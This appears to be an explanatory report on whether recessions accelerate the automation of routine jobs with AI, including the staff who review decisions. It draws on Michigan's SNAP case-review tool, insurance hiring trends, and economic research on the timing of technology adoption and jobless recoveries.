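# Recessions, AI replacement of workers, and the loss of human oversight staff

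## Recessions, routine work and the people who check decisions

A recession, a broad fall in economic activity, forces many businesses and public bodies to do their work with less money. Research finds that routine jobs in the US disappeared mostly in and around past recessions. Organisations can now buy AI systems that read documents, assess claims and draft decisions, so a recession might push them to hand such work to AI quickly, including the work of the people who look for mistakes. Whether this would happen, and how much damage would follow, depends on business cycles, technology and institutions.

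Michigan's Department of Health and Human Services already faces a version of the choice. It decides who in the state receives help from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the food-aid programme that serves roughly 36 million Americans. Until now the federal government has paid the full cost of the benefits. Under a 2025 federal law, most states will pay a share from October 2027, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Are Rushing to Respond As Congress’ SNAP Cost Shift Approaches*. Each state's share depends on its payment error rate, which counts both overpayments and underpayments. States with a rate of 6% or more can owe 5, 10 or 15% of benefit costs, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. Michigan's rate was nearly 10%.

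David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told state senators in March 2026 that staff could review only a relatively small number of cases by hand, according to Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Other states have the same difficulty. Code for America's *Reducing Payment Error Rates for SNAP* advises agencies to focus their reviews on the most error-prone cases, because reviewing every case is neither feasible nor sustainable. Michigan instead bought an AI case reader that looks for errors and inconsistencies before the state approves a payment, though human eligibility specialists still make the decisions. The software completed 17,500 reviews in three months. According to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026), Knezek said this was far more than a person or a team could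 do in a year, and that about 1,500 case reads had turned up more than $150,000 in potential errors.

Congress caused this, not a recession. But if a recession cut Michigan's tax revenue while layoffs brought in more applicants, the department could keep its specialists and let the queue grow, or keep fewer of them and rely more on the tool. It could also let the tool approve the simpler cases alone. An insurer with falling premium income and a backlog of claims would have much the same options.

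### What counts as a recession

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, keeps the standard chronology of US recessions. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* sets three criteria: the fall in economic activity must be deep enough, spread across the economy and last more than a few months. An extreme reading on one criterion can partly make up for a weak reading on another. The most recent recession qualified this way, although it lasted only from a peak in February 2020 to a trough in April. The dating committee has lately given most weight to payroll employment and to real personal income without government transfers. It does not use the familiar rule of two consecutive quarters of falling output, which the 2001 recession did not meet.

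A recession ends when economic activity stops falling, which can be long before workers get their jobs back. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, the 2007–2009 recession ended in June 2009, but payroll employment kept falling for another eight months and did not pass its earlier peak until May 2014. When output grows again but employment does not, economists call it a jobless recovery. To find a recession's effect on jobs, researchers also have to look at the months after it.

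The official dates also come late. For the six recessions since 1980, the committee announced the peak four to twelve months after it happened. Employers respond to their own falling revenue, so many will have decided whom to cut before the committee announces the recession.

### Tasks, automation and delegation

Economists who study automation usually sort work by task, because a single job title can cover very different activities. Routine tasks follow well-defined procedures, while non-routine tasks require judgement, persuasion or adjustment to unpredictable surroundings. Both kinds can be cognitive or manual.

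| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Data entry, bookkeeping, processing a simple claim | Settling a disputed claim, managing staff, designing a product |
| Manual | Assembly-line work, sorting parcels | Home care, cleaning, repairing a burst pipe |

Most jobs mix routine and non-routine work. A claims adjuster, who investigates insurance claims and works out what the insurer owes, may follow a checklist for a dented bumper in the morning and spend the afternoon on a serious injury for which no checklist exists. Insurers have cut back on hiring entry-level claims staff while keeping senior adjusters for complicated files, according to Sellers (2026), in *Insurance keeps losing jobs. AI is only part of the story*. Generative AI can work through a messy file without a programmer having written a rule for every step, so the distinction between routine and non-routine work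 is now a poorer guide to what a computer can take over.

Automation means using machines or software for tasks that people used to do. Delegation to AI is narrower. It means that an organisation lets an AI system make or carry out decisions that a person used to make or carry out. Michigan uses software that scans pay stubs and enters the figures, which a person can verify. This automates data entry but does not delegate a decision. If the software also granted or refused the benefit, that would be delegation.

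The case reader falls somewhere in between. Formally, it only flags discrepancies for a specialist to resolve, but its role in practice depends largely on what specialists do with the cases it does not flag. If a specialist with a growing caseload approved all of those without opening them, the department would have delegated the approvals to the case reader, regardless of its rules.

### Operators, reviewers and auditors

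People discussing "human oversight" often conflate three roles. An operator does the task or runs the system that does it. A reviewer checks individual decisions made by another person or a machine. An auditor or regulator examines whether the whole system produces acceptable decisions across thousands of cases. In a benefits office, the eligibility specialist is the operator, and a colleague who rereads the file before payment is a reviewer.

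Michigan also has an example of the auditor's role. In 2013 the state's unemployment agency, which is separate from the food-aid department, introduced an automated system to detect fraud. Route Fifty reports that the state's Auditor General later examined 22,000 of the cases the system had marked as fraudulent and found that 93% involved no fraud. A reviewer checking a single case could have corrected one false accusation, but only a review of many cases could show that the system was wrong most of the time.

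Oversight staff are people whose job is to check, question, stop or reverse decisions. They include reviewers, auditors, inspectors and content moderators. They also include operators who supervise a system and can halt or overrule it, as Michigan's specialists can overrule the case reader. Including operators matters when counting losses because, as software takes over more of a task, their work shifts from doing the task to watching the software do it. An organisation that cuts operators may therefore remove a safeguard that was never listed as one.

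An institution risks losing its oversight capacity, which includes how many decisions it can check, how well it checks them, and whether it can reverse the wrong ones. One of these can improve while another gets worse. Michigan's tool has clearly raised the number of checks. Their quality is harder to judge because, as Blake notes, state officials have not disclosed how often the tool flags a correct case. The official error rate offers little help because it leaves out eligible people whom the state wrongly turns away, so a state could improve its rate while refusing more families who qualify.

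Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, said in the Route Fifty article that people accused by the old unemployment system could reach a human being only by appealing to an administrative law judge. She said even that review meant little because nobody could explain the system's determinations. The appeal therefore added almost nothing to the state's ability to reverse errors. A count of reviewers is likewise only a rough measure of oversight, because a small team with good tools and real authority may catch more errors than a large one without them.

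### A chain of four links

The worry that a recession would strip institutions of human oversight rests on four claims:

1. Downturns speed up automation.
2. AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies.
3. Oversight jobs are among those that organisations cut.
4. The lost oversight capacity is hard to rebuild.

The full argument requires all four claims to be true, so it is less likely to be true than any one of them. For example, if each claim were 80% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all four are true would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%.

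The claim that downturns speed up automation would be false if firms replaced routine workers at the same pace in good years and bad, or if recession layoffs reflected only lost sales, with no new technology taking over the work. Recent insurance figures give some reason to doubt the claim. Sellers reports that US finance and insurance employment fell from 6,733,400 in August 2025 to 6,651,100 a year later, a loss of about 1.2% outside a recession. In July 2026 Allianz Partners, Allianz's travel insurance and assistance arm, planned to cut as many as 1,800 jobs while it adopted AI, according to Claims Journal's *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs* (2026). Some employers evidently make such cuts without a recession. They might still make them faster in one, but testing that would require comparable figures from a recession. It is also unclear how many of the lost jobs went to AI. Robert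 Hartwig, a finance professor and former chief economist of the Insurance Information Institute, considers the causation murky and recalls similar predictions in 1999, when insurers opened online sales portals and pundits expected agents to become obsolete.

AI would depart from the earlier pattern if employers adopted it so readily in good times that a recession could do little to speed up adoption. It would also depart from the pattern if it proved too unreliable for the work, or if a recession left employers unable to afford installing it.

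Oversight jobs would escape cuts if employers protected them when budgets shrank, perhaps because the law requires them or because mistakes cost more than salaries. Texas provides slight evidence of this. The state's health agency has asked the legislature for money to make more than 600 temporary eligibility positions permanent while its backlog of Medicaid and SNAP applications grows, according to Ruhman (2026), in *Texas health agency asks lawmakers for additional funding*. Budget pressure and a long queue led to a request for more staff, but it is still only a request, it was made outside a recession, and the positions are mainly for operators who process applications. Reviewers who check finished work have no similar backlog of applicants to justify keeping them.

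The last claim fails if organisations can rehire the people they let go, or if AI checks decisions at least as well as those people did. Rehiring could prove difficult in insurance, for example, where postings for entry-level adjusters have fallen by 50% since early 2024. *Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as insurers turn to AI* (Rodriguez, 2026) points out that without junior posts, insurers stop producing experienced adjusters. The shortage would appear only years later, when today's senior staff retire. Economists call an effect that outlasts its cause in this way hysteresis. But job postings measure hiring, not skill, so the loss of expertise is for now an inference.

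Some of the danger would remain even if the first claim were false. If automation proceeds steadily, regardless of the business cycle, organisations can still cut their reviewers and struggle to replace them. But the cuts would not be abrupt, which removes the risk that many institutions lose the same kind of staff at the same time. Michigan's case suggests that a change in funding rules could also put dozens of states under pressure at once, in the middle of an economic expansion.

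### The US economy in late 2026

By most measures the United States was not in a recession at the end of 2026. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Corporate profits also rose. The growth figure had been revised sharply upward. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) attributes the revision to consumer spending and business investment, much of it driven by the construction of AI infrastructure. Even before the revision, Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) put its recession indicator, which is based only on output figures, at just 3.5%.

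The labour market looked weaker. Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and revisions removed 78,000 jobs from the two previous months. Yet the unemployment rate slipped to 4.0%. The payroll figure comes from a survey of employers, and the unemployment rate comes from a survey of households, which counts people as unemployed only if they are available for work and looking for it. Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labour force shrank by about 178,000 that month, so unemployment could fall without any hiring. Over the year, the labour force shrank by a million people.

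Economists read the report in opposite ways. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics saw an economy at or near full employment, with few idle workers left to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called the report "shockingly weak" and described a "low hire, low fire" market. By the NBER's criteria, a loss of 6,000 jobs is not deep, and one month is not long. Private employers added 6,000 jobs while governments shed 12,000. Inflation of nearly 4% may be the larger threat, since it could lead the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates.

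Long's description fits claims adjusting, where employers have shrunk the entry level by hiring less. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) cites figures from the job site Glassdoor showing that, by November, insurance as a whole had lost jobs for 13 months in a row. But payroll statistics sort workers by industry, so they don't show how many of the people who left were reviewers.

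Nobody has yet observed a US recession with generative AI in wide use. The 2020 recession came too early and lasted only two months. Any forecast of what the next one will do to human reviewers therefore assumes that employers will use AI much as they used older technology in a handful of past recessions. The comparison is most direct for data entry and simple claims work, which computers were already taking over. It is much less direct for people whose job is to question decisions, because older technology could rarely do that job.

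## Why a firm might wait for a downturn to automate

A firm may wait for a recession to replace staff with software, even if the software would save it money in any year. Economists usually explain the wait by the opportunity cost of adoption, which is the profit a firm gives up while it switches, on top of the purchase price. An insurer that moves its claims work to a new system, for example, has to retrain adjusters, transfer files and put up with months of slow service. It loses less profit by doing this when sales have collapsed than when customers are plentiful, because the people who stop work to learn the new system were not earning the firm much anyway.

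### How the idea developed

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that capitalism grew through "creative destruction", in which new products and methods drive out old ones, and that much of this destruction happened in depressions. In 1934 he called depressions a form of "adjustment to previous economic change" (quoted in Dal Pont Legrand and Hagemann, 2016, *Business cycles, growth and economic policy*). He believed that most remedies for a depression would also prevent the adjustment, though he rejected the view that governments should do nothing. In his account, badly run firms survive a boom and fail in the slump that follows, which explains why old methods disappear in downturns but not why a healthy firm would choose to reorganise during one.

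Hall (1991), in *Labor Demand, Labor Supply, and Employment Volatility*, treated reorganisation as a choice. In his model, people can spend an hour either producing goods or building organisational capital, which is the value of having the right workers in the right jobs with the right equipment. This capital wears out as products and skills become obsolete. Hall compared the process to a professional's office, where papers pile up during a busy spell and the owner tidies up at the first lull. He also assumed that an hour of reorganising is worth about as much whether few people or many are doing it, so a small drop in the value of producing goods could move a great deal of labour into reorganising. His evidence came mainly from job search, and he said little about machines.

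The economists Aghion and Saint-Paul applied the same reasoning to investment in *On the Virtue of Bad Times*. In their model, firms put more capital and labour into improving their technology or management during recessions, because they forgo less profit by doing it then.

A slump can also modernise an industry without any firm planning it. In *The Cleansing Effect of Recessions*, Caballero and Hammour modelled an industry in which each production unit, such as a factory, keeps the technology it opened with and closes once revenue no longer covers its running costs. When demand falls, prices fall too, and the oldest units become unprofitable sooner. But an industry can also shrink by opening fewer new units. If openings fall enough, prices hold up and the old units survive, an effect they called insulation. In US manufacturing data, they found that insulation was far from complete, since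 job destruction responded to the business cycle much more strongly than job creation did.

### A rule for when to adopt

The argument about timing fits in one line. Let S be the present value of the savings from a new system, meaning what all the future savings together are worth today. Let K be the installation cost, d the output lost during the switch, measured in years, and p the firm's annual profit. The firm adopts when

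S > K + d × p

Suppose the savings are worth $5m, installation costs $3m and the switch costs the firm half a year's output.

| | Good year | Slump |
|---|---|---|
| Annual profit (p) | $6m | $2m |
| Profit lost in the switch (d × p) | $3m | $1m |
| Installation cost (K) | $3m | $3m |
| Total cost of adopting | $6m | $4m |
| Savings (S) | $5m | $5m |
| Decision | Wait | Adopt |

The firm buys the system in the slump because stopping work has become less expensive, though the system is no better and no cheaper to install. With these numbers, the firm adopts it whenever annual profit falls below $4m.

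The example holds the savings, S, fixed, which is reasonable for a temporary slump. A system that lasts ten years will do most of its work after sales recover, while the halt costs only what the firm would have earned over the next few months. If managers expected the slump to last a decade, they would also expect smaller savings, and the case for adopting would be weaker.

The rule depends on d being well above zero. Aghion and Saint-Paul (1998), in *Virtues of Bad Times*, distinguished improvements that reduce current production from those whose cost doesn't depend on it. For the second kind, d is zero and profit drops out of the rule, so automating costs no less in a slump. Some AI tools may come close to the second kind, if an employer can switch them on without stopping work.

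### The model of Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel

Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2018), in *Short-Run Pain, Long-Run Gain*, include the opportunity cost in a model of the whole US economy. Firms start with an old technology that relies heavily on routine workers. A new technology that needs more high-skill workers arrives in the mid-1980s. Its productivity starts at a tenth of the old technology's and rises to one and a half times that level over 75 years.

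Every year, each firm with the old technology either produces as usual or tries to switch. If it tries, it produces nothing that year. Hiring more skilled workers and renting more equipment improves its odds, but only about one attempt in three succeeds, so a switch takes three years on average. The firm makes the attempt when

chance of success × value of gaining the new technology > cost of the skilled workers and equipment + this year's profit

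This is the adoption rule again, with d equal to one year and S reduced to allow for failure. A recession cuts this year's profit. It also cuts the value of the new technology somewhat, because the slump fades by only about 15% a year. But that value includes profits far in the future, which the slump hardly affects, so more firms decide to switch.

To imitate the Great Recession of 2007–2009, the three economists add a shock to their model in 2008 that lowers output by almost 10%. The share of workers in routine jobs falls by 1.43 percentage points in the model between the end of 2007 and the end of 2008, compared with 1.90 points in the actual US economy. Without the recession, the model's share falls by only 0.61 points over the same year. More than half of the model's decline therefore comes from the recession, and the rest from technological change that was happening anyway.

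The close fit is encouraging but does not establish that firms behaved this way. Kopytov and colleagues assume the halt in production rather than measuring it. Their model also has no unemployment, since everyone is either working or in training. And a fall in the actual routine share is not enough to show that firms automated, because layoffs caused by lost sales could also produce it.

Firms may also delay automating because they expect a recession. In an extra exercise, Kopytov and colleagues assumed that everyone learned in 2003 that an ordinary recession would arrive in 2008. Firms with the old technology postponed switching until then, and adoption jumped by more in the slump than it did without the warning. Aghion and Saint-Paul (1993), in *Uncovering Some Causal Relationships*, had already noted that expecting future recessions weakens the incentive to improve productivity today.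 Kopytov and colleagues consider the effect secondary, and their exercise probably overstates it, since no employer knows the date of the next recession five years ahead.

### Changing the date or the final extent

According to the model, the routine share would have reached its observed level by 2012 even without the Great Recession. If so, the losses would have happened anyway, and the recession brought them forward by a few years.

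The adoption rule gives the same result. If improvements in the technology raise the savings in the example by $0.4m a year and profit stays at $6m, the firm adopts in the third year, when the savings reach $6.2m and first exceed profit. If a slump arrives now, the firm adopts immediately, but in both cases it has the new system three years from now.

A recession does change how many firms automate at the same time. In good times, firms with different costs and profits would adopt AI in different years. A recession lowers profits at most of them at once and can compress several years of adoption into one or two. For the people who check decisions, this bunching could matter more than how many firms eventually automate. If a few insurers replaced their claims reviewers each year, the others could see what went wrong before following, which they couldn't do if they all switched in the same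 year.

Kopytov and colleagues do not really test whether a recession can alter the final extent of automation. They fix the new technology's path in advance and make the recession temporary, so their model economy reaches the same final state with or without it. In reality, a slump might have lasting effects. For example, a burst of sales could help a software supplier improve its product, or a firm could lose the experienced staff it would need to return to the old method.

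### Other reasons for change to cluster in slumps

Managers may have reasons to wait besides lost profit. Replacing a department in a profitable year angers staff, unions and local politicians, so a manager might put it off until a recession provides an excuse. Hall describes a finding by the economists Steven Davis and John Haltiwanger that in recessions a small number of firms make very large job cuts, while employment at most other firms grows at its normal rate. We would expect this pattern if managers had been postponing cuts, but factories that close for lack of orders produce it too, so the evidence for the excuse theory is thin.

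Employers are also usually reluctant to cut the pay of existing staff, so in a downturn revenue falls while the wage bill per worker does not. Replacing a worker therefore still saves about as much as before, at a time when the firm most needs to save money. If wages fell as fast as sales, keeping staff would become cheaper and a machine would save less.

Finally, older firms go bankrupt. Caballero and Hammour cite research by Timothy Bresnahan and Daniel Raff on American car makers in the Great Depression. When the Depression began, part of the industry still relied on skilled craftsmen instead of mass production. Plant closures accounted for a third of the fall in the industry's employment, and they mostly hit the smaller, less productive craft plants. Most of those plants never reopened, so the industry would have become more mechanised even if no craft producer had decided to modernise.

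The firms that go bankrupt in a recession are not always the least efficient. LSE Business Review's *The ‘cleansing effect’ of recessions* (2017) describes a model of US firms in which survival depends on the ability to borrow as well as on efficiency. Foster, Grim and Haltiwanger (2014), in *Reallocation in the Great Recession*, found that in earlier downturns jobs moved between producers faster than usual, and in ways that raised productivity more. In the Great Recession this movement slowed and raised productivity less. If new technology caused the rapid fall in the share of routine jobs in 2008, most of the change probably took place inside surviving firms.

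### What could make a firm wait longer

Several features of a recession work against automating. The most obvious is that a firm may be unable to pay. In the slump in the earlier example, adopting costs $4m in total and saves $5m, but the firm still has to find the $3m installation cost. If it has no spare cash and its bank will lend only $2m, it cannot adopt. When the economy recovers, it can borrow the money but no longer wants to, because the total cost is back to $6m.

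In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Roussanov accepted that firms may find it hard to restructure if a recession also tightens access to capital. The model of Kopytov and colleagues places no such limit on borrowing. Caballero and Hammour revised their earlier view in *The Cost of Recessions Revisited*, concluding that recessions reduce restructuring on balance, even though closures cluster in them. In *Creative Destruction and Development* (2000), they linked this to the tight financial conditions that follow a crisis. These conditions matter for automation because closing an old plant advances it only if someone can afford to open a newer one.

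Weak demand can also reduce the savings from automation. An insurer with fewer claims saves less by processing them automatically. A firm also saves less by replacing staff when labour has become cheaper, for instance because it has so many applicants that it can fill vacancies at lower salaries. In the example, the firm no longer adopts in the slump if the savings fall by more than one fifth, to below $4m.

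Uncertainty gives firms a further reason to hold off. *Uncertainty and Unemployment* (2016) uses data on US manufacturing plants from 1972 to 2009 to show that the risks facing individual businesses rise in recessions. A firm that cannot tell whether its customers will return may delay an investment that would be expensive to undo. Crouzet and Eberly note that spending on equipment and buildings is among the most cyclical parts of the economy, and that economists often connect this with uncertainty. In the manufacturing data, however, the risk peaks early in a downturn, so the delay might last only months and adoption might pick up late in the recession or after it.

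Labour hoarding, or keeping workers who are not fully needed, also slows replacement. Firing workers costs money, and so does recruiting and training new ones when sales recover. These costs matter more when a new system might fail. A firm whose switch has only a one-in-three chance of working in a given year would be reckless to dismiss everyone who knows the old method. A firm that hoards labour can still automate, because underused staff have time to install and test a new system, and the firm can let them go once it works.

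All of these arguments depend on an organisation having less work in a recession, but Michigan's food-aid department would have more. The department has no profit to lose during a switch to automation, but the switch would delay decisions for families, and that delay would do more harm in a recession. Such an agency might automate because of a smaller budget or an unmanageable queue, rather than idle time, but the opportunity-cost theory barely covers those reasons.

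### Why research spending falls in recessions

The best-known evidence against the theory concerns research and development (R&D). Like reorganisation, R&D takes resources away from production now in return for higher productivity later, so by the theory firms should do more of it in a slump. *Why Don't Recessions Encourage More R&D Spending?* (Barlevy, 2005) found that they do less. In almost every US recession year between 1954 and 2002, either R&D spending or the number of scientists and engineers working on it fell.

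Access to credit is one possible explanation. Berman, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment*, followed 13,000 French firms from 1994 to 2004. Firms without borrowing problems raised their R&D in bad times, as the theory predicts, while firms with tighter credit cut it. The difference appeared only in sectors that depend heavily on outside finance or have few physical assets to offer lenders as security.

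Barlevy's American figures do not fit this explanation well. He looked separately at listed companies with at least $50m in cash and at those with a net worth of at least $150m, roughly the top third of his sample on each measure. Their R&D growth fell even more in recessions than other firms' did. He suggests that imitation explains this. Rivals can learn from a new invention and soon reduce its profits, so a company wants to launch it when sales are strong and it can earn a lot quickly.

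That explanation applies much less to buying technology than to inventing it, because a firm that installs a machine already on general sale gives its rivals nothing to copy. Barlevy therefore expects such upgrades, and training in established skills, to cluster in recessions, and he cites studies in which retooling and reorganisation did so. An insurer that buys a finished claims system is making this kind of upgrade, so falling R&D is weak evidence that employers would put off automating claims work in a recession. Only records of what firms bought and installed can show whether they speed it up.

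## When routine jobs disappeared: the employment record

If firms put off automating until business is slow, routine jobs should disappear in bursts around recessions and hold roughly steady in between. Routine employment in the United States followed this pattern from 1990 to 2017. Jaimovich and Siu (2012), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, found that 88% of the fall in routine employment came during a recession or within six months of one. They later extended their data to the end of 2017. Most later research on automation and the business cycle builds on their finding or disputes it.

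### Sorting and counting the jobs

Jaimovich and Siu used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. Their data start in July 1967, when the government corrected faults in the survey's methods. For each type of work, they divided the number of people employed by the population aged 16 and over.

They assigned whole occupational groups, rather than individual jobs, to one side or the other, and left out farm workers.

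| Type of work | Occupational groups |
|---|---|
| Routine cognitive | Sales; office and administrative support |
| Routine manual | Production; transport; construction; installation and repair |
| Non-routine cognitive | Management, business and finance; professional and technical work |
| Non-routine manual | Services such as cleaning, home care and bar work |

This sorting is coarse, and it puts some oversight staff in each group. The government's classification of occupations places benefits eligibility specialists and insurance claims clerks in office support, so they count as routine. It places auditors and claims adjusters in business and finance, so they count as non-routine. The record of routine jobs therefore covers many of the operators who process cases but few of the people who audit the results.

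Routine employment per head was fairly constant until the late 1980s. From its peak in 1990 to the end of 2017, it fell by 29 log points, or about 25%. A log point is a change of 0.01 in the natural logarithm of a number. For small changes it is almost the same as 1%, but the difference grows as changes get larger. Economists like log points because they add up. If employment falls by 10% and then rises by 10%, it ends 1% below where it started, whereas a fall of 10 log points and a rise of 10 cancel exactly. A researcher can therefore divide a long decline into periods and calculate how much of it occurred in each.

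Jaimovich and Siu defined a window around each recession, from six months before the peak to six months after the trough. The three windows cover about a fifth of the months between 1990 and 2017 but contain 88% of the decline, or roughly 25 of the 29 log points.

Routine employment per head fell in steps, mostly around recessions. It fell by 3.5% up to the trough of the 1991 recession and by another 1.8% in the two years after it, then stayed almost flat until the next recession. It fell by 6.2% in the two years around the 2001 trough, then levelled off again. It fell by 11.3% in the two years around the 2009 trough, and at the end of 2017 it was still 3.9% below its level at that trough.

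These figures are per head, so where they are flat, employers were adding routine jobs about as fast as the population grew. Routine work was therefore not visibly disappearing in the good years of the 1990s and 2000s.

### Recoveries without jobs

The same study offers an explanation for jobless recoveries. Before the mid-1980s, employment began to grow again soon after output did. After the next three recessions, it kept falling for well over a year.

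| Year the recession ended | Share of job losses in routine occupations | Months from trough until employment turned up | Months from trough until employment regained its trough level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 97% | 6 | 16 |
| 1975 | 97% | 4 | 10 |
| 1982 | 145% | 2 | 4 |
| 1991 | 89% | 17 | 31 |
| 2001 | 91% | 23 | 55 |
| 2009 | 94% | 23 | 76 |

On average, employment began to rise about 4 months after the trough in the early recessions and 21 months after in the recent ones. Output recovered almost as fast in the recent recessions as in the early ones, regaining half its losses in nine months on average instead of seven. Routine jobs' share of the fall in employment in 1982 exceeds 100% because non-routine employment grew during that recession while routine employment fell.

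To see how much routine jobs mattered, Jaimovich and Siu recalculated the three recent recoveries. They kept the actual figures for non-routine jobs but let routine jobs recover as they had, on average, after the three early recessions. In this calculation, total employment began to rise five to seven months after each trough, and the recoveries were no longer jobless. When they instead changed only the non-routine jobs, employment still showed no clear recovery. The exercise is arithmetic and doesn't explain why routine jobs failed to recover.

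A rival explanation has little to do with technology. For decades women's employment was catching up with men's, which lifted employment after every recession. As the gap narrowed, this effect weakened. Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2023), in *Women, Wealth Effects, and Slow Recoveries*, estimate that this accounts for 60–75% of the slowdown in recent recoveries. The two explanations may overlap, since one groups workers by occupation and the other by sex, and women hold most office-support jobs. But if Fukui and colleagues are right, automation explains much less of the jobless recoveries than Jaimovich and Siu's calculations suggest, though the stepwise fall in routine jobs would still need explaining.

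### Were these jobs always volatile?

Routine jobs could disappear in recessions even if no firm automated because of a recession. The economists Christopher Foote and Richard Ryan found in *Labor-Market Polarization over the Business Cycle* that middle-skill jobs, most of them routine, had always been more cyclical than other jobs, partly because many are in volatile industries such as construction and manufacturing.

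Suppose an economy starts with 100 routine jobs, and technology removes one every year. Suppose also that the business cycle removes nine jobs in a recession year and restores one in each of the nine good years that follow. Employment falls by ten in the recession year, then stays flat because each restored job offsets the one that technology removes. The decade's entire net loss of routine jobs therefore occurs in the recession, even though technology removes jobs at the same pace throughout.

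Jaimovich and Siu reply that these jobs used to come back. After the recessions of 1970, 1975 and 1982, routine employment began to recover within seven months of the trough. They found the same contrast within individual states. In the median state hit by the 1982 recession, routine employment had grown within two years by 141% of what it had lost. After the 2009 recession, it kept falling in most affected states.

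Gaggl and Kaufmann (2019), in *The Cyclical Component of Labor Market Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, grouped occupations by how their employment moved over the business cycle, without considering the tasks involved. The two resulting clusters roughly match routine and non-routine work, which supports Foote and Ryan's view that routine jobs have their own cycle. But both clusters also began to behave differently around 1990, and without that change employment would have recovered more strongly after each of the next three recessions.

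Something other than the usual cycle therefore affected employment after 1990. It could still have been steady erosion, as in the invented example, where the jobs also stop coming back. The employment record is equally consistent with firms automating during the slump and with firms laying people off as they always did, then finding over several years, as software gradually improved, that they didn't need to rehire.

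Either way the staff leave suddenly, so a claims office would be short of people just as quickly. But steady erosion would make the first claim in the chain false. The aftermath also differs, because a firm that automated in the slump has a system in place when its clerks go, while one that only cut staff may spend years without either clerks or software.

Volatile industries explain only part of the decline. Manufacturing accounts for 37% of the fall in routine jobs per head since 1990, and construction for 6%. Outside manufacturing, routine employment per head fell by 22 log points, or about 20%. Jaimovich and Siu also find the staircase pattern in routine cognitive jobs alone, the jobs in their evidence most like those at a benefits office or an insurer.

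The kind of work evidently mattered a great deal, even among people with the same schooling. For those whose education ended with high school, routine employment per head fell by 13.2% in the 2009 recession, while non-routine employment fell by only 0.5%.

### Other countries

Computers and industrial robots spread throughout the rich world, so if they cause jobless recoveries, countries other than the US should have had such recoveries too. Graetz and Michaels (2017), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, tested this with 71 recessions in 17 developed countries, including the US, between 1970 and 2011. They used data on hours worked in 28 industries in each country, counted the two years after each recession as the recovery, and asked whether recoveries after 1985 were weaker than earlier ones.

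Output recovered more slowly after 1985, but Graetz and Michaels found no statistically significant slowdown in the recovery of hours worked. They also found no sharper slowdown in industries that rely heavily on routine tasks, such as finance and retail, or in industries where robots could replace more of the labour. Hours in industries with a lot of computer equipment grew more slowly in the first year of recent recoveries, but the effect was gone by the second.

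In the US, growth in hours in the first year of recovery worsened after 1985 in more routine industries relative to less routine ones, by about 2 log points for an industry one standard deviation more routine than average. Across all 17 countries, the figure was about 0.3 log points, well within the margin of error. Graetz and Michaels thus confirm the pattern in the US but conclude that it does not hold generally.

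Their test follows industries, but most of the shift away from routine work takes place inside industries. If an insurer dismisses 50 clerks and hires 50 analysts, hours in the insurance industry do not change. Graetz and Michaels partly addressed this problem by looking separately at workers with mid-level education, who did no worse in recent recoveries. But education is an imperfect guide to who does routine work, as Jaimovich and Siu's figures for high-school graduates show.

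Jaimovich and Siu's international test gave a different result from Graetz and Michaels's. They compared the jobs that 14 West European countries gained in the year after each recession with the jobs lost during it. Before 1990, countries on average gained 1.44 times as many jobs as they had lost. After 1990, they kept losing jobs, by a further 0.73 times the original loss. Output recovered about as strongly in both periods. Differences in method could explain the disagreement, since Graetz and Michaels measured hours instead of jobs, included countries such as Japan and South Korea, and did not scale each recovery by the depth of the recession. Jaimovich and Siu lacked comparable data on occupations abroad, so they could not link the slow job recoveries to routine work. They concluded that the worldwide link needs further study.

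*Do recessions accelerate routine-biased technological change in Western Europe?* (Rabensteiner and Guschanski, 2025) follows routine jobs directly, using surveys of individual workers in 15 countries from 2003 to 2018. Routine jobs declined over the whole period, but more slowly in the industries that the Great Recession hit badly. Annual growth in routine employment was about 2 percentage points higher in those industries than in the ones the recession hardly touched. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the recession had sped up the decline.

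The pattern varied within Europe, however. *The persistence and nature of the labor reallocation shock* (Steijn, 2024) found that middle-income jobs in the Netherlands declined strongly during the same crisis, while low- and high-paid jobs grew in relative terms, much as in the US.

Researchers have proposed several reasons why the US might be different. American firms may use information technology more aggressively, and Graetz and Michaels point to research on differences in adoption between countries. Technology would still be the cause under this explanation. Congress also extended unemployment benefits in recent recessions, which may have slowed hiring by allowing people to hold out for better wages. Longer benefits could explain weak recoveries in general, but it is harder to see why they would affect clerks and machine operators so much more than cleaners or managers.

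The decline of American unions fits the pattern better. A firm that once had to negotiate over layoffs can now use a recession to replace workers permanently. Rabensteiner and Guschanski make a related argument about European rules that keep dismissals expensive even in a slump. If they are right, a recession makes replacing workers cheaper mainly in countries without such rules, so the American record is a poor guide to what would happen in France or Germany.

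Nobody has yet separated these explanations, and several could be true together. This may not matter much for a forecast about American employers, because the US figures already include the effects of American law and management. It matters more if US institutions change, or if someone applies the 88% figure to another country.

### The 2020 recession

Three recessions are a small sample, and the 2020 recession did not follow their pattern. The US lost 20 million jobs in April 2020, but most of the people who lost them expected to return. In *Where Have All the Workers Gone?*, Forsythe, Kahn and colleagues (2022) followed people who had a job in February or March 2020 and none in April. Nearly 60% were waiting for their employer to call them back and were not looking for other work, compared with 9% in the same months of earlier years. Of those rehired by June, 87% went back to the industry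 they had left.

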